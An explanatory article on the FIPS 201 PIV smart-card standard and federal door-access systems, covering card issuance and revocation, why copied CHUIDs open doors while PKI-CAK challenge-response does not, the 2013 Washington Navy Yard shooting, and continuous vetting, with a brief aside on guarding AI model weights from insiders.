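# FIPS 201 PIV credentials and high-assurance physical access in US government facilities

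## Federal badges, door systems and the cryptography they use

The Personal Identity Verification (PIV) card is the smart card that US federal employees and contractors use to enter buildings and log in to computers. It is the size of a payment card, with a printed photograph and name and a chip that stores cryptographic keys and biometric records. The military version is called the Common Access Card. Federal Information Processing Standard 201 (FIPS 201), published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), specifies what the card contains, how an agency issues it and how a machine can check it. To open doors with the card, a building also needs a reader, a controller, a lock and a record of who may enter, which together make up a physical access control system (PACS).

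### The 2004 directive and the versions of the standard

The PIV card originated in *Homeland Security Presidential Directive/HSPD-12*, which President George W. Bush issued on 27 August 2004. In it, he objected to "wide variations in the quality and security" of the identification that people used to enter federal facilities at risk of terrorist attack. *Federal Building Security* (2018), a Government Accountability Office (GAO) audit for Congress, cites the attacks of September 11, 2001 as an example of the kind of threat the directive was meant to address.

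The remedy was a single mandatory identification standard for the executive branch. Bush gave the Secretary of Commerce six months to issue it and set four requirements. Agencies had to verify a person's identity on sound criteria before issuing a card. The card had to strongly resist fraud, tampering and counterfeiting, and machines had to be able to authenticate it quickly. Only accredited issuers could provide it. The standard also had to offer several levels of security so that agencies could choose one suited to each location. Once the standard was issued, agencies had four months to set up a compliant card program and eight months to require the card for entry to buildings and computer systems "to the maximum extent practicable", which left them considerable discretion. The order exempted identification for national security systems, which are broadly the computer systems used for intelligence,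 military command and classified work.

NIST met the six-month deadline and released FIPS 201 in February 2005. A light revision, FIPS 201-1, followed in March 2006 and added an electronic flag for cardholders whose background investigation was still incomplete. A larger revision, FIPS 201-2, came in August 2013. It made a facial image and four pairs of keys mandatory on every card, raised the card's maximum life from five years to six, and downgraded the use of the card's freely readable identifier, the CHUID, to open doors. The current version is FIPS 201-3, NIST's *Personal Identity Verification (PIV) of Federal Employees and Contractors* (2022), published in January. It removed the CHUID check, allowed supervised remote identity checks, and widened the rules for related credentials on phones and other devices. NIST's policy is to review the standard within five years, so the next review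 is due by January 2027. Some of the revision has already begun. NIST's *Working Drafts* (2026), released in June, propose changes to the PIV standards to support cryptography that can withstand quantum computers.

### Who does what

NIST writes the standard, and the Secretary of Commerce approves it. NIST also writes companion documents. The most important one for doors is *Guidelines for the Use of PIV Credentials in Facility Access*, last revised in June 2018. That document is mostly advice on its own. Its authority comes from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets policy for the agencies and oversees how they carry it out. *Physical Access Control Systems 101*, a guide on the government's identity-management website, explains that OMB's memorandum M-19-17 of May 2019 requires agencies to use PIV credentials for entry to federal facilities and to follow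 the NIST guidelines when they do.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing and property, tests the equipment and publishes the Approved Products List from which agencies must buy. The Interagency Security Committee sets the rules for judging how much risk a non-military facility faces and what protection it needs. The Department of Homeland Security chairs the committee, which has 66 member agencies, according to GAO.

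Each department remains responsible for issuing its cards and running its doors. A building with approved readers, a proper risk rating and valid cards can still have a badly configured door. NIST warns in the preface to FIPS 201 that conforming to the standard does not make a particular installation secure, and that a conforming product does not guarantee the security of the system around it.

### From card to lock

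According to the Security Industry Association (2024), a trade body, a basic door system has six parts: a credential, a reader, a locking device, a switch that senses whether the door is open, a request-to-exit device and a controller. A federal system adds a central server, a database of cardholders and software that checks whether a card is still valid.

Suppose that a government chemist named Ortega wants to enter a laboratory. The signal takes this route:

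1. Ortega holds the card to the reader. A contactless card has no battery, so the reader powers the chip through a magnetic field and exchanges messages with it by radio.
2. The reader passes the messages to the controller, a small computer that may serve several doors. NIST notes that the controller usually runs or supports the authentication check, while the reader is the interface to the card.
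3. The controller, or validation software working with it, establishes that the card is genuine and that its issuer has not cancelled it.
4. The controller takes an identifying number from the card and looks for it in the access control list, which records who may pass this door.
5. If it finds a match, the controller releases the lock and the server logs the entry.

The door position switch lets the system raise an alarm when someone opens the door without a release, an event the Security Industry Association labels "Door Forced Open". The request-to-exit device, often a button or motion sensor on the inside, signals that someone is leaving, so that an ordinary departure does not set off the alarm.

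The lookup in step 4 can go wrong on older systems, which often cannot handle a long identifier and shorten it. If two cards have the same remaining digits, the system will treat their holders as one person and give both the same privileges. NIST calls this an identifier collision and advises agencies to compare at least the card's full 14-digit identifier.

Systems also differ in where the list is kept. *Physical Access Control Systems 101* describes the standalone PACS, which serves one site and typically has no connection to the agency's network, as the most common arrangement. Each site then keeps its own records, staff must enroll their cards again wherever they work, and news that someone has left may arrive late. An enterprise PACS covers most or all of an agency's sites, so an administrator can withdraw a person's access at all of them in one step. It requires a network connection,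 so the agency must defend the door system like any other computer system. GSA's *Physical Access Control Systems (PACS) Customer Ordering Guide* (2025) also discusses systems that run partly in the cloud, but notes that some agencies still prefer equipment on their own premises for control or because they handle classified work.

### Identification, authentication and authorization

Much confusion about PIV comes from treating steps 3 and 4 above as the same thing. Identification means working out who somebody is or, in the case of a badge, reading the claimed identity recorded on it, such as Ortega's. Authentication means establishing confidence that the claim is true. Authorization is permission, such as the decision by whoever runs the laboratory that Ortega may go in.

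FIPS 201 covers authentication. It covers background checks and card production at length, but only because a card can be no more trustworthy than the process that issued it. "Authorization and access control decisions are outside of the scope," NIST writes. NIST repeats the point for doors in its facility guidelines, explaining that a successful check at a reader means only that the system has verified the cardholder's identity to a certain level of assurance. The guidelines also leave out intrusion detection, control over people leaving, and the physical enforcement of a decision to refuse entry.

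This division lets one card work across the government. A Coast Guard building can authenticate a card from the Environmental Protection Agency even if the holder has never been there, but the door will stay shut unless somebody at the Coast Guard has put that person on the list. Authenticating a card does not correct an outdated list, so if Ortega moves to another job and nobody removes the old entry, the card will pass every cryptographic test and the laboratory door will open.

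### Something you have, know and are

Authentication uses three kinds of evidence, called factors: something you have (here, the card), something you know (here, a personal identification number, or PIN), and something you are (such as a fingerprint, face or iris). Two pieces of evidence of the same kind count as one factor because one mishap can easily expose both. For example, a person who writes down a PIN may well write down a password beside it.

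When someone enters a PIN at a door, the keypad sends it to the PIV card, and the card's chip checks it. A correct PIN unlocks functions on the chip, including the use of its main authentication key, rather than opening the door directly. NIST requires at least six digits and allows no more than ten wrong attempts in a row before the card blocks further tries, so a thief who has the card cannot work through the million possible six-digit codes.

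For biometric checks, the card normally stores an image of the face and templates of two fingerprints, which are compact records of the features that a machine compares. Iris images are optional. Usually the holder enters the PIN, the system reads the stored record from the card, and a sensor takes a fresh sample for comparison. When a biometric comparison is not possible, for example because the holder has no usable fingerprints, NIST recommends a check with the card's main key and PIN.

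The number of authentication factors required at a door should depend on what the door protects. GAO describes some doors where the cardholder only scans the card, others where the cardholder inserts it and types a PIN, and the most sensitive, where the cardholder also gives a fingerprint or another biometric. A PIN stops a stranger who finds a lost card, but it does little to stop a cardholder from lending the card and sharing the PIN. A biometric comparison guards against such lending, which is why NIST credits biometrics with making the card non-transferable.

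### Keys, signatures, certificates and revocation

A door system must also distinguish a real card from a copy. Another device can record and replay any data that a card gives out freely. To prevent such copying from working, the PIV card uses two mathematically linked keys, a private key that never leaves the chip and a public key that anyone may have. The chip uses the private key to produce a signature, a number that depends on both the key and the message. Anyone with the public key can verify the signature without being able to forge one.

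RSA, one of the signature methods that PIV cards use, is simple enough to show with tiny numbers. Multiply two primes, 3 and 11, to get 33. Ortega's public key is the pair (33, 3), and the private key is 7. The key-maker chose 7 because 3 × 7 = 21, which leaves a remainder of 1 on division by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20, and this relation makes the two keys undo each other. Now the door picks a random number, say 4, and sends it to the card as a challenge. The card raises 4 to the power of its private key and keeps the remainder on division by 33:

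4⁷ = 16,384, which leaves 16.

The card returns 16. The door raises that to the power in the public key:

16³ = 4,096, which leaves 4.

That is the number the door sent, so the card must hold the private key. An eavesdropper who records the answer 16 gains nothing unless the door happens to send 4 again, and real challenges are far too long and random for that. Forging an answer to a new challenge requires the private key, and the way to find it from the public key is to split 33 into 3 and 11. A child can do that. The 2048-bit numbers in PIV's version of RSA run to more than 600 decimal digits, and no published method lets an ordinary computer factor a properly chosen number of that size in any useful time. (Real systems also scramble and pad the message before signing it, which closes off some shortcuts that the toy version leaves open.)

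This exchange is a challenge-response, which a PIV card can perform in two main ways. One of them, PKI-CAK, needs no PIN. The exchange proves that the card holds the private key that matches (33, 3), but not that (33, 3) is linked to Ortega, since anyone can make a key pair.

A certificate supplies that link. It is a short digital document containing a statement such as "the public key (33, 3) belongs to card 4471 and is valid until 30 June 2028", and a certification authority signs it with its own private key. The door checks the authority's signature the same way it checked the card's. To do so it needs the authority's public key, which may come in another certificate signed by a higher authority, and so on up to a key that the building's administrators have installed and chosen to trust. Engineers call this process path validation. NIST requires every authority that issues PIV certificates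 to belong to one federal hierarchy, so a door can check cards from agencies that its owners have never dealt with.

Suppose Ortega leaves the card on a train. The certificate in the chip still has a valid signature and does not expire until 2028, so anyone who picks up the card can pass any door that does not require a PIN or a fingerprint. When Ortega reports the loss, the authority revokes the certificate. It cannot alter the lost chip, so it publishes the revocation, either in a certificate revocation list, which is a signed list of cancelled certificates, or through an online service that answers queries about a single certificate. The revocation has no effect at a door until the door system retrieves it.

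Many systems store the results of earlier validity checks to save time, and NIST points out that a revoked card will still appear valid until the system refreshes them. According to GAO, which cites GSA and its testing contractor, a system must deny access if it has not confirmed a card's validity with the issuer within the past 18 hours. A lost card may therefore work at some doors for part of a day after its owner reports it, even when the system is working correctly, unless the guards also remove it from the local list.

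### Model weights and people inside the building

A company or government may want to keep the weights of frontier AI models, the most capable models of their time, behind such doors. Weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training, and they hold nearly everything that training produces. Anyone who copies them can run the model on suitable computers without the developer's permission and can try to remove its safeguards. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

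A remote attacker has to break in over a network and then move all that data out through connections that the developer can monitor and throttle. Someone in the building may have more direct routes, such as removing a drive from a server, plugging a device into a maintenance port or using a colleague's unlocked workstation. Encryption and locked racks can close some of these routes, but technicians, cleaners and contractors often have good reasons to be near the machines, and a door system will admit them because they are authorized to enter.

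## How a PIV card is issued and withdrawn

Suppose a company wins a contract to maintain the instruments in Ortega's laboratory and gives the work to a technician named Tran. Before Tran can use a PIV card at any door, the agency has to establish who she is and decide whether to trust her with one. FIPS 201-3 sets the rules for both steps and for renewing or canceling the card later.

### Request, documents and fingerprints

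An authorized official must request Tran's PIV card for her, a step agencies usually call sponsorship, and the issuer must confirm that the request is valid. The issuer may be the agency's own badge office or an outside firm, but the agency is responsible for the result either way.

She then appears in person with two original, unexpired identity documents. NIST requires at least one to come from a short list that includes passports, permanent resident cards, military ID cards and driver's licenses that meet the federal REAL ID rules. The second may be a different type of document from the same list or come from a longer list that includes Social Security cards, birth certificates and voter registration cards. Trained staff examine the security features of both. If the names differ, Tran must also show evidence of a formal name change.

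An applicant who lives far from an issuing office can use a supervised remote station instead. A trained operator watches the whole session over high-resolution video, staff at the site guard the equipment, and the applicant may not leave until the session ends. If the station cannot capture usable biometrics, the applicant has to travel to the issuing office.

Unless Tran already has a suitable investigation on file, staff take all ten of her fingerprints to search the FBI's databases. They also need two fingerprints and a photograph for the card. These sessions may happen months apart and in different cities, so someone with no criminal record could give the fingerprints for the search and another person could turn up for the photograph. To prevent this, the issuer must compare the applicant's biometrics at each later visit with those from an earlier session.

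NIST also requires agencies to divide the work of issuing cards so that "a single corrupt official" cannot issue one to the wrong person. For instance, one employee might approve the request, a second examine the documents, and a third hand over the card, though each agency decides the exact division. Two officials who conspire could still defeat this safeguard, but the issuer must keep an auditable record of each enrollment, which would help investigators trace them.

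Bush's directive allowed only accredited providers to issue cards. In practice each agency accredits its own process, following NIST's guidelines for issuers (SP 800-79), and the head of the agency or a deputy approves it in writing.

### The background investigation and identity assurance level 3

The federal government requires at least a Tier 1 investigation for every PIV cardholder, and a higher tier for more sensitive jobs. An adjudicator weighs the findings and decides whether the person is eligible.

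The agency may give Tran a card before her investigation is complete, once the investigation has begun and an adjudicator has approved the results of the FBI's criminal history check. If the rest of the investigation has an unfavorable result, the agency must terminate the card. An optional marker in one of her certificates shows how far the investigation had progressed, but only as of the day of issue.

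This timing affects NIST's argument for placing PIV cards at identity assurance level 3, the highest of the three levels of identity checking in its document SP 800-63A. Tran needs only one piece of evidence that meets the requirements for "Strong" and one that meets the lower requirements for "Fair". The issuer also doesn't have to compare the details on Tran's documents with the records of the offices that issued them, as SP 800-63A would otherwise require. NIST justifies both concessions by treating the background investigation as a compensating control, a safeguard that makes up for the absence of another. In slides for a public workshop on the draft standard, NIST also counted hiring procedures and suitability decisions as compensating controls.

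To pass the investigation, a forger who can produce two convincing documents also needs a personal history that matches them, and the fingerprint search may expose an applicant whom the FBI already knows under another name. But only the criminal history check must be complete when Tran collects her card, and the rest of the investigation may have barely started. An impostor with good forgeries and no fingerprints on file could therefore use a card until the investigation uncovers the fraud.

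When the card is ready, the issuer compares Tran with the biometric records from her enrollment and gives her the card if they match. If they do not match or no record is available, she must show two identity documents again, and an operator compares her face with the photograph printed on the card.

### What the finished card holds

A reader can reach the chip through the metal contacts on the front of the card or by radio. A card with an optional secure messaging key can also encrypt the radio exchange, and over that protected channel it can do most of what it otherwise does only through the contacts. NIST calls this channel the virtual contact interface. The chip holds the PIN and the following items:

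| Item | On which cards | Rule for using or reading it |
|---|---|---|
| PIV authentication key and certificate | All | The key works only after the holder unlocks the card, through the contacts or the virtual contact interface |
| Card authentication key and certificate | All | The key works without a PIN, through the contacts or by radio |
| CHUID | All | Any compatible reader can read it without a PIN, through the contacts or by radio |
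| Two fingerprint templates and a facial image | All | Readable only after a correct PIN, through the contacts or the virtual contact interface |
| Digital signature key and certificate | Holders with a government email account | The holder must authenticate to the card for every signature |
| Key management key and certificate, for encryption | Holders with a government email account | The key works only after the holder unlocks the card, through the contacts or the virtual contact interface |
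| Iris images | Optional | Same as the fingerprint templates |
| Separate fingerprint templates for comparison inside the chip | Optional | The chip makes the comparison and never releases the templates |
| Secure messaging key | Optional | The key works without a PIN, through the contacts or by radio |

The card authentication key lets Tran pass a door with a tap, but it authenticates only the card. The PIV authentication key stays locked until she enters her PIN or, on a card that supports it, passes a fingerprint comparison inside the chip, so a successful check with that key is also evidence of who is holding the card. Once she has unlocked it, the key can keep working without further prompts. She must unlock the signature key again for each signature, which prevents a malicious program from signing documents without her knowledge while her card is in the computer.

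The PIN also protects the cardholder's biometric records, so someone who finds the card or hides a reader near it cannot extract fingerprints or a facial image. But any compatible reader in range can read the card's identifying numbers and expiry date from the CHUID without a PIN. Agencies may issue sleeves that block radio signals to prevent this.

The chip itself has to generate the PIV authentication key and the signature key, so not even the issuer has a copy of either.

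### Renewal, loss and the end of the job

When the card nears expiry, Tran can get a new one without repeating the full process. The issuer confirms that she is still eligible, matches her biometrics and revokes the old card. It may reuse biometric records for up to 12 years, enough for two full-length cards, although matching errors generally increase as the records age. The new card has new identifying numbers, so a door system that lists Tran under the old ones needs an update before it will admit her.

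Resetting a forgotten PIN normally requires a biometric match, even at an unattended kiosk. Otherwise a thief could get around the limit on wrong guesses by asking for a new PIN.

If Tran loses the card, the issuer must complete the revocation within 18 hours of learning of the loss. NIST recommends faster emergency procedures where 18 hours is too long. Separately, a door system may rely on an earlier validity check for up to 18 hours. In the worst case the two periods add up, so for up to 36 hours after Tran reports the loss, the card could still open a door that doesn't require a PIN, even if the issuer and the door system both stay within their limits.

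The agency must also terminate the card if Tran moves to other work and no longer needs access to federal buildings or systems, if she dies, if an adjudicator finds her ineligible, or if her identity proves false. The issuer collects and destroys the card if it can, updates its own databases and the government's central record of eligibility, and cancels any related credentials on her phone or other devices. If it cannot collect the card, it must have the certificates revoked, again within 18 hours of notification. If it has destroyed the card, it does not need to have them revoked, because the card's private keys no longer exist.

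The 18-hour deadline starts when the agency is notified, which may be well after Tran's last day. Her employer will know first that she has left, and if nobody there tells the agency, the deadline never starts. Federal auditors have found cards that agencies failed to collect or cancel. If Tran soon joins another federal contract, the new issuer can use her existing enrollment record and skip the document check, as long as her investigation is still valid and her biometrics match.

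### The Washington Navy Yard shooting

According to NIST, a valid authentication certificate is sufficient proof that an agency issued the card and has not revoked it. It does not show what the holder intends to do. At 7:44 a.m. on 16 September 2013, Aaron Alexis used a valid Common Access Card to drive into the Washington Navy Yard, a naval headquarters complex in the capital. The U.S. Navy's *Report of the Investigation into the Fatal Shooting Incident* (2013) describes what followed. At 8:02 he entered Building 197, where his employer had assigned him to update classified computers. He used a valid temporary building pass at the electronic reader and walked past the guard station with a hidden sawed-off shotgun. At about 8:15 he began shooting. He killed 12 people and wounded four before law enforcement officers shot him dead.

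The electronic checks worked as intended. Staff had given Alexis access to Building 197 without first verifying his security clearance, but the Navy later confirmed that his credentials were in order, so verifying it would not have kept him out. Guards might have found the gun in a random inspection. The Department of Defense's *Internal Review of the Washington Navy Yard Shooting* (2013) found that the base had not carried out random bag and vehicle inspections as policy required, but concluded that nobody could know whether more inspections would have caught him.

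Both reviews put more weight on his vetting, which had gone wrong over six years. In 2007 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which then investigated people for the Defense Department, learned that Seattle police had arrested Alexis in 2004. He had shot out a man's tires with a handgun, but he told the interviewer that he had deflated them in retaliation, and OPM never obtained the police report. In March 2008 Navy adjudicators cleared him for information up to Secret, the middle of the three classification levels, on condition that he sort out his debts. They had no way to check whether he did.

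The Department of Defense rated 31% of OPM's investigations as inadequate or incomplete, so this lapse was not isolated. Part of the reason may be that routine investigations involved little work. OPM charged $210 for a contractor's Secret investigation, compared with $3,959 for a Top Secret one. These figures concern security clearances, but they also matter for ordinary PIV cards because NIST relies on a background investigation to make up for a lighter check of documents.

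Police arrested Alexis twice more while he was in the Navy, in 2008 for disorderly conduct and in 2010 for firing a gun in Fort Worth. His squadron's officers did not think to report either arrest to the adjudicators because his daily work did not involve classified information. When The Experts, an information technology subcontractor, hired him in September 2012, his clearance was still valid and the Defense Department's clearance database showed no misconduct. The company also searched for criminal convictions and found none, since the authorities had dropped every charge.

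The last warnings came in August 2013, while Alexis was working at a naval base in Newport, Rhode Island. He told colleagues and police that three people were following him from hotel to hotel, talking to him through the walls and using a microwave machine to keep him awake. Late on 6 August, The Experts decided to take him off the job and cancelled his visit notice. The next day, the company recorded that he no longer needed classified access. Its security officer believed this would keep him off the base. The U.S. Navy judged that belief mistaken and said the company should have reported him and taken back his government credentials.

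On 9 August the company's managers decided that they had only rumor and innuendo and that a report might violate his privacy. They restored his access and sent him to other sites, including the Navy Yard from 9 September. The Newport city police had faxed their own report to the base, but the base police had no training in passing such information to the people who oversee clearances.

In its review, the U.S. Navy concluded that Alexis would have lost his access if the contractors had reported the August episode and officials had judged the report properly and acted on it. The Department of Defense was less confident that a report would have helped, noting that the database in which the company should have filed it was built to manage clearances and offered no route to mental health professionals. It also said that neither personnel vetting nor physical security was equipped to prevent this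 kind of violence.

The Navy's conclusion depends on several people acting correctly within about five weeks. That was possible, and cancelling Alexis's card would have been quick once an adjudicator had ruled against him. But losing the card would not have treated his illness or taken away his gun, so the violence might have happened somewhere else.

### Continuous vetting

In 2013, Secret clearance holders were reinvestigated every ten years. Alexis's investigation had closed in 2007, so the next was not due until 2017. Between investigations, the system depended on people to report themselves or one another. The Defense Department received about 45,000 such reports a year for 4.6 million people eligible for classified access, or roughly one for every hundred people.

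An Army trial suggested how much this missed. The Automated Continuing Evaluation System, which could search more than 40 government and commercial databases, checked 3,370 soldiers, civilian employees and contractors and found unreported derogatory information on 731 of them, more than one in five. The Department of Defense said the information was serious in 99 cases, which involved problems such as drug abuse, domestic abuse or money trouble. The Army revoked the clearances of 55 of those people and suspended the access of the other 44. At the time, the system could check at most 100,000 people a year, about 4% of the 2.5 million who actually had access to classified information.

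Regular searches of this kind could well have alerted adjudicators to Alexis's arrests in 2008 and 2010. They would have been much less likely to pick up the events in Newport, where the police took a report but made no arrest. The government still needed a colleague or an employer to tell it about those events.

The Department of Defense review therefore recommended continuously evaluating everyone with a clearance and setting up a central office, the DoD Insider Threat Management and Analysis Center, to combine the results of database searches with reports of worrying behavior. It also recommended faster work on a system that would let military bases share access information and keep checking people against government databases.

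The review found the same pattern in the 2009 shooting at Fort Hood, an Army base in Texas, and in Chelsea Manning's 2010 leak of classified documents. In each case the person had a clearance and legitimate access to the site, and had shown signs of trouble beforehand.

Former defense official Paul Stockton and retired admiral Eric Olson led an independent review alongside the internal one. The Sun Journal (2014) reported that both reviews found the Pentagon had focused too much on walls and perimeters and too little on threats from its own workforce. *Hagel Details New Security Actions After Navy Yard Shooting* (Pellerin, 2014) describes the March 2014 news conference at which Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel set out the steps the department was taking in response.

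Under the 2022 standard, cardholders must now meet any reinvestigation or continuous vetting requirements for their position to stay eligible for a PIV card, whether or not the job involves classified information. The adjudicator reports the person's eligibility and any enrollment in continuous vetting to the government's central record. NIST does not specify which databases to search or how often. It tells issuers to get the latest rules from their agency's personnel security office, because the officials who set federal vetting policy can change those rules without revising FIPS 201.

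## How one door checks a card

The front door of the building where Ortega works opens with a tap of a PIV card and requires no PIN or fingerprint. Suppose an attacker copies everything Ortega's card gives out without a PIN onto another card. The copy will open the door if the system only reads the CHUID, but it will fail if the system uses PKI-CAK, the challenge-response that needs no PIN.

### What the CHUID contains

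The CHUID holds two numbers that identify the card, the card's expiration date, the issuer's signature over this data, and the certificate that a reader needs to check the signature. The older of the two numbers is the Federal Agency Smart Credential Number, or FASC-N. Its first 14 digits, the FASC-N Identifier, are enough to single out one card among all those that federal agencies have issued. With the sample values that NIST uses in its facility guidelines, Ortega's would look like this:

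| Field | Digits | Value on Ortega's card |
|---|---|---|
| Agency code | 4 | 3728 |
| System code | 4 | 8377 |
| Credential number | 6 | 123456 |

A door's access control list can contain all 14 digits, which admits only this card. It can contain just the first eight, which admits every card with the same agency and system codes (often one site within an agency). Or it can contain the first four, which admits the whole agency. NIST does not allow a list to cut the number anywhere else. A rule that accepted any agency code beginning with 37, for example, would let in people from unrelated agencies.

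The FASC-N has 18 more digits for details like the holder's personal number, but issuers may fill several of these fields with zeros. The CHUID's other identifier, the card UUID, is 16 bytes. Compatible cards from issuers outside the government also have a card UUID, and their FASC-Ns may not be unique.

### Why a copied CHUID works

The issuer's signature protects the CHUID against alteration. If the attacker changes the credential number from 123456 to 123457, the signature no longer matches, and a reader that checks it will reject the card. But an exact copy of Ortega's CHUID includes the signature and passes the same check, because the check confirms that the issuer signed the data but not which chip the data is on.

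NIST describes two ways to read a card from a distance. In skimming, the attacker hides a reader, such as in a briefcase, and uses it to power the card and request its data. This works from at least 25 cm away, and the range is limited mainly by the need to power the card through a magnetic field. In sniffing, the attacker only listens while a legitimate reader powers the card from a few centimeters away. The attacker's receiver doesn't have to power the card, so it can be much farther away, and NIST cites a reported distance of about 10 meters.

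A shielded sleeve prevents skimming, but Ortega has to take the card out to open the door, and an attacker can sniff the exchange then. The card and reader can encrypt their exchange if both support secure messaging, but this feature is optional. An attacker might also do without radio equipment and persuade Ortega to hand over the card for a moment.

Door systems can leak the data too. NIST strongly recommends that they not store complete CHUIDs, presumably because anyone who stole the database could make working copies of every card in it. A system can instead store the identifying numbers or a hash, a short value it computes from the CHUID for comparison.

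Some readers do not check the signature. An attacker then does not need Ortega's data, because a device that presents one invented CHUID after another may eventually match a number in the access control list. NIST expects this attack to be extremely difficult when the reader checks signatures.

The CHUID alone also does not let a reader check whether the card's authentication certificates have been revoked. If Ortega loses the card and the certification authority revokes its certificates, the card can still open a CHUID door until it expires or someone removes its number from the list. NIST's solution is to collect a certificate when the holder registers with the door system and recheck it regularly. This stops the lost card, but not a copy of a card that is still valid.

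### From accepted practice to removal

NIST once accepted the CHUID for opening an outer door. The first edition of its facility guidelines, *A Recommendation for the Use of PIV Credentials in Physical Access Control* (MacGregor, Mehta and colleagues, 2008), allowed it at the outermost access point if a guard also looked at the card. The card authentication key was optional then, so the CHUID was the only thing a door could read by radio from every PIV card. A brochure from FICAM (2011), the government's program for managing identities and access, still listed the CHUID with a visual check among the available methods.

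In 2013, FIPS 201-2 made the card authentication key mandatory and deprecated the CHUID method, so agencies could still use it but should expect a later version to remove it. Cards issued under the earlier version could last up to five years, so for some time some cards used at doors still lacked the key. The 2018 facility guidelines dropped the combination of CHUID and visual check. NIST had concluded that each of the two gave "LITTLE or NO" confidence in the holder's identity, and apparently saw little benefit in combining them.

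Agencies were slow to switch. In *Physical Access Control and PIV*, a set of NIST slides written before the current standard, Ferraiolo and Regenscheid described PKI-CAK as "sparingly in use". They noted that agencies replace door equipment slowly and that a busy entrance needs a fast, touch-and-go check. They proposed removing the CHUID method from the standard but keeping it in the facility guidelines as a "legacy mechanism" for use according to risk. The 2022 edition of NIST's *Personal Identity Verification (PIV)* removed the method from the standard, nine years after it was deprecated. The guidelines, whose latest edition is from 2018, still list it as deprecated.

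The CHUID itself is still mandatory on every card because other checks use it. Biometric checks can take the card's expiration date from it, along with the certificate for verifying the issuer's signature on the stored fingerprints. Door systems also use its identifying numbers in their access control lists. Reading these numbers is safe as long as the system then authenticates the card.

### The same attacker at a PKI-CAK door

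NIST divides PKI-CAK into six steps:

1. The reader gets an identifier from the card and enough information to determine its card authentication certificate.
2. The reader sends the card a challenge and asks it to sign.
3. The card signs the challenge with its card authentication private key.
4. The reader or controller verifies the signature with the public key in the certificate.
5. The reader or controller checks that the certificate is valid.
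6. The system uses the card's identifier to decide whether to open the door.

FIPS 201-3 puts the certificate check before the challenge. The order does not affect the outcome, because the card has to pass both.

The attacker's card presents Ortega's real FASC-N and certificate, which anyone can read without a PIN. But when the reader sends a challenge, the card can't sign it because it doesn't have Ortega's private key. The standard forbids the chip to export that key, so neither skimming nor sniffing could have captured it.

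The attacker might replay an answer that Ortega's card gave earlier. In the toy version of RSA, Ortega's public key was (33, 3), and the card answered the challenge 4 with 16. Suppose the attacker recorded that 16, and today the door sends 5. The right answer is now 14, since 5⁷ = 78,125, which leaves 14 on division by 33. The attacker's card sends 16 instead, and the door cubes it:

16³ = 4,096, which leaves 4.

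The door sent 5, so it refuses the card. For this reason, the Secure Technology Alliance's *Industry Recommendations for Implementing PIV Credentials with Physical Access Control Systems* (2019), a trade association's plain-language guide to the NIST document, recommends PKI-CAK to protect against replay.

If the attacker generates a new key pair and signs the challenge with the new private key, the signature fails verification because the door checks it with the public key in Ortega's certificate. Putting the new public key into that certificate breaks the authority's signature, and a homemade certificate does not lead back to an authority the door system trusts.

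An attacker who works for the government might try to use their own valid PIV card with Ortega's number. FIPS 201-3 prevents this by requiring the system to make the final decision using the identifier in the certificate it has just validated. The system would therefore look for the attacker's own number in the list. When a check uses several data objects from a card, NIST requires the system to confirm that they all contain the same identifier.

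GSA tests whether products do this. Its test manual, *Physical Access Control Systems (PACS) Functional Requirements and Test Cases (FRTC)* (2023), describes a set of deliberately faulty cards, some of which imitate the work of a well-funded attacker. A product must refuse to register a card with another card's CHUID, another card's card authentication certificate, a private key that does not match its certificate, or revoked certificates. GSA will not put a product on its Approved Products List if the product fails a test in the most serious class, which includes the tests for the copied certificate, the mismatched key and the revoked certificates. The test for the copied CHUID is one class lower.

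If a system runs these tests only at registration, an attacker with a copied card can avoid them, because Ortega has already registered the number. A slide presentation from the Secure Technology Alliance stresses that a system must check signatures and challenge the private key at the time of access as well as at enrollment.

PKI-CAK does not stop an attacker who steals Ortega's card instead of copying it, because the real card will sign the challenge. NIST says the method has "low resistance" to use of the card by someone else and gives "some confidence" in the holder's identity.

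### Checking that the certificate is still good

Credential validation means checking that a credential was legitimately issued and has not expired or been revoked. Checking that it was legitimately issued relies on path validation, which links Ortega's certificate to a trust anchor, the authority whose public key the administrators installed. They must install the key by a method they trust, such as copying it directly from one device to another, because the system will accept it without further proof.

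Without this path validation, an attacker could set up a false certification authority and use it to put mathematically correct signatures on any certificate or fingerprint record. NIST warns that a fingerprint check would accept a card forged this way, since the forged record would match the attacker's own finger.

A system needs to check more than the signatures in the chain. GSA also tests whether a product detects an intermediate authority whose certificate has expired, has been revoked, or does not permit it to sign other certificates. If systems ignored that last restriction, anyone with an ordinary certificate could issue others that appeared to come from the trust anchor. A system should also check that the certificate was issued for the purpose at hand, since the same federal hierarchy also issues certificates for signing documents and encrypting email.

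FIPS 201-3 requires every authority that issues PIV certificates to provide both a revocation list and an online status service, and each certificate contains the addresses of both. A system can use a downloaded list during a network failure until the list expires. An online query needs a working connection when the card is tapped, and its answer is only as current as the responder's data, which the authority must update at least as often as it issues lists. GSA's *Functional Requirements and Test Cases* requires a product to refuse to register a card if it finds no revocation information or only an expired list.

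Online queries can delay people at the door, and some sites have no connection to the authority. NIST therefore allows a caching status proxy, a server that periodically checks the status of all registered cards and stores the results so that the door system can get a quick reply. NIST says the proxy should update at least once every 24 hours. It also recommends protecting the stored data against tampering, since changing an entry from "revoked" to "valid" would make a canceled card work again.

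Suppose the proxy refreshes its records at 6:00 on Monday morning, and at 6:10 the authority publishes the revocation of Ortega's stolen card. How long the thief can use the card depends on the refresh interval:

| How the door system learns of revocations | When it starts to refuse the card | Time the thief has after revocation |
|---|---|---|
| Online query at every tap | At the first tap after 6:10 on Monday | None |
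| Proxy refreshes every hour | 7:00 on Monday | 50 minutes |
| Proxy refreshes every 18 hours | Midnight on Monday | 17 hours 50 minutes |
| Proxy refreshes every 24 hours | 6:00 on Tuesday | 23 hours 50 minutes |

The 18-hour row reflects the limit that GAO reported, which is shorter than the 24 hours NIST allows. A system that followed the 18-hour limit but refreshed only once a day would turn everyone away for the last six hours before each refresh.

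In its 2015 blog post *NIST Looks at EMV to Speed Up Physical Access with PIV*, Pomcor criticized the proposal for a caching proxy for not discussing its security implications. It warned that infrequent rechecks could greatly extend the time a stolen card works. Most proxies have an adjustable recheck interval, so agencies can reduce this risk. Refreshing hourly uses more network traffic but shortens that time by most of a day in the example above. Guards can act even faster by removing Ortega's number from the local list, although that protects only the doors that use the list.

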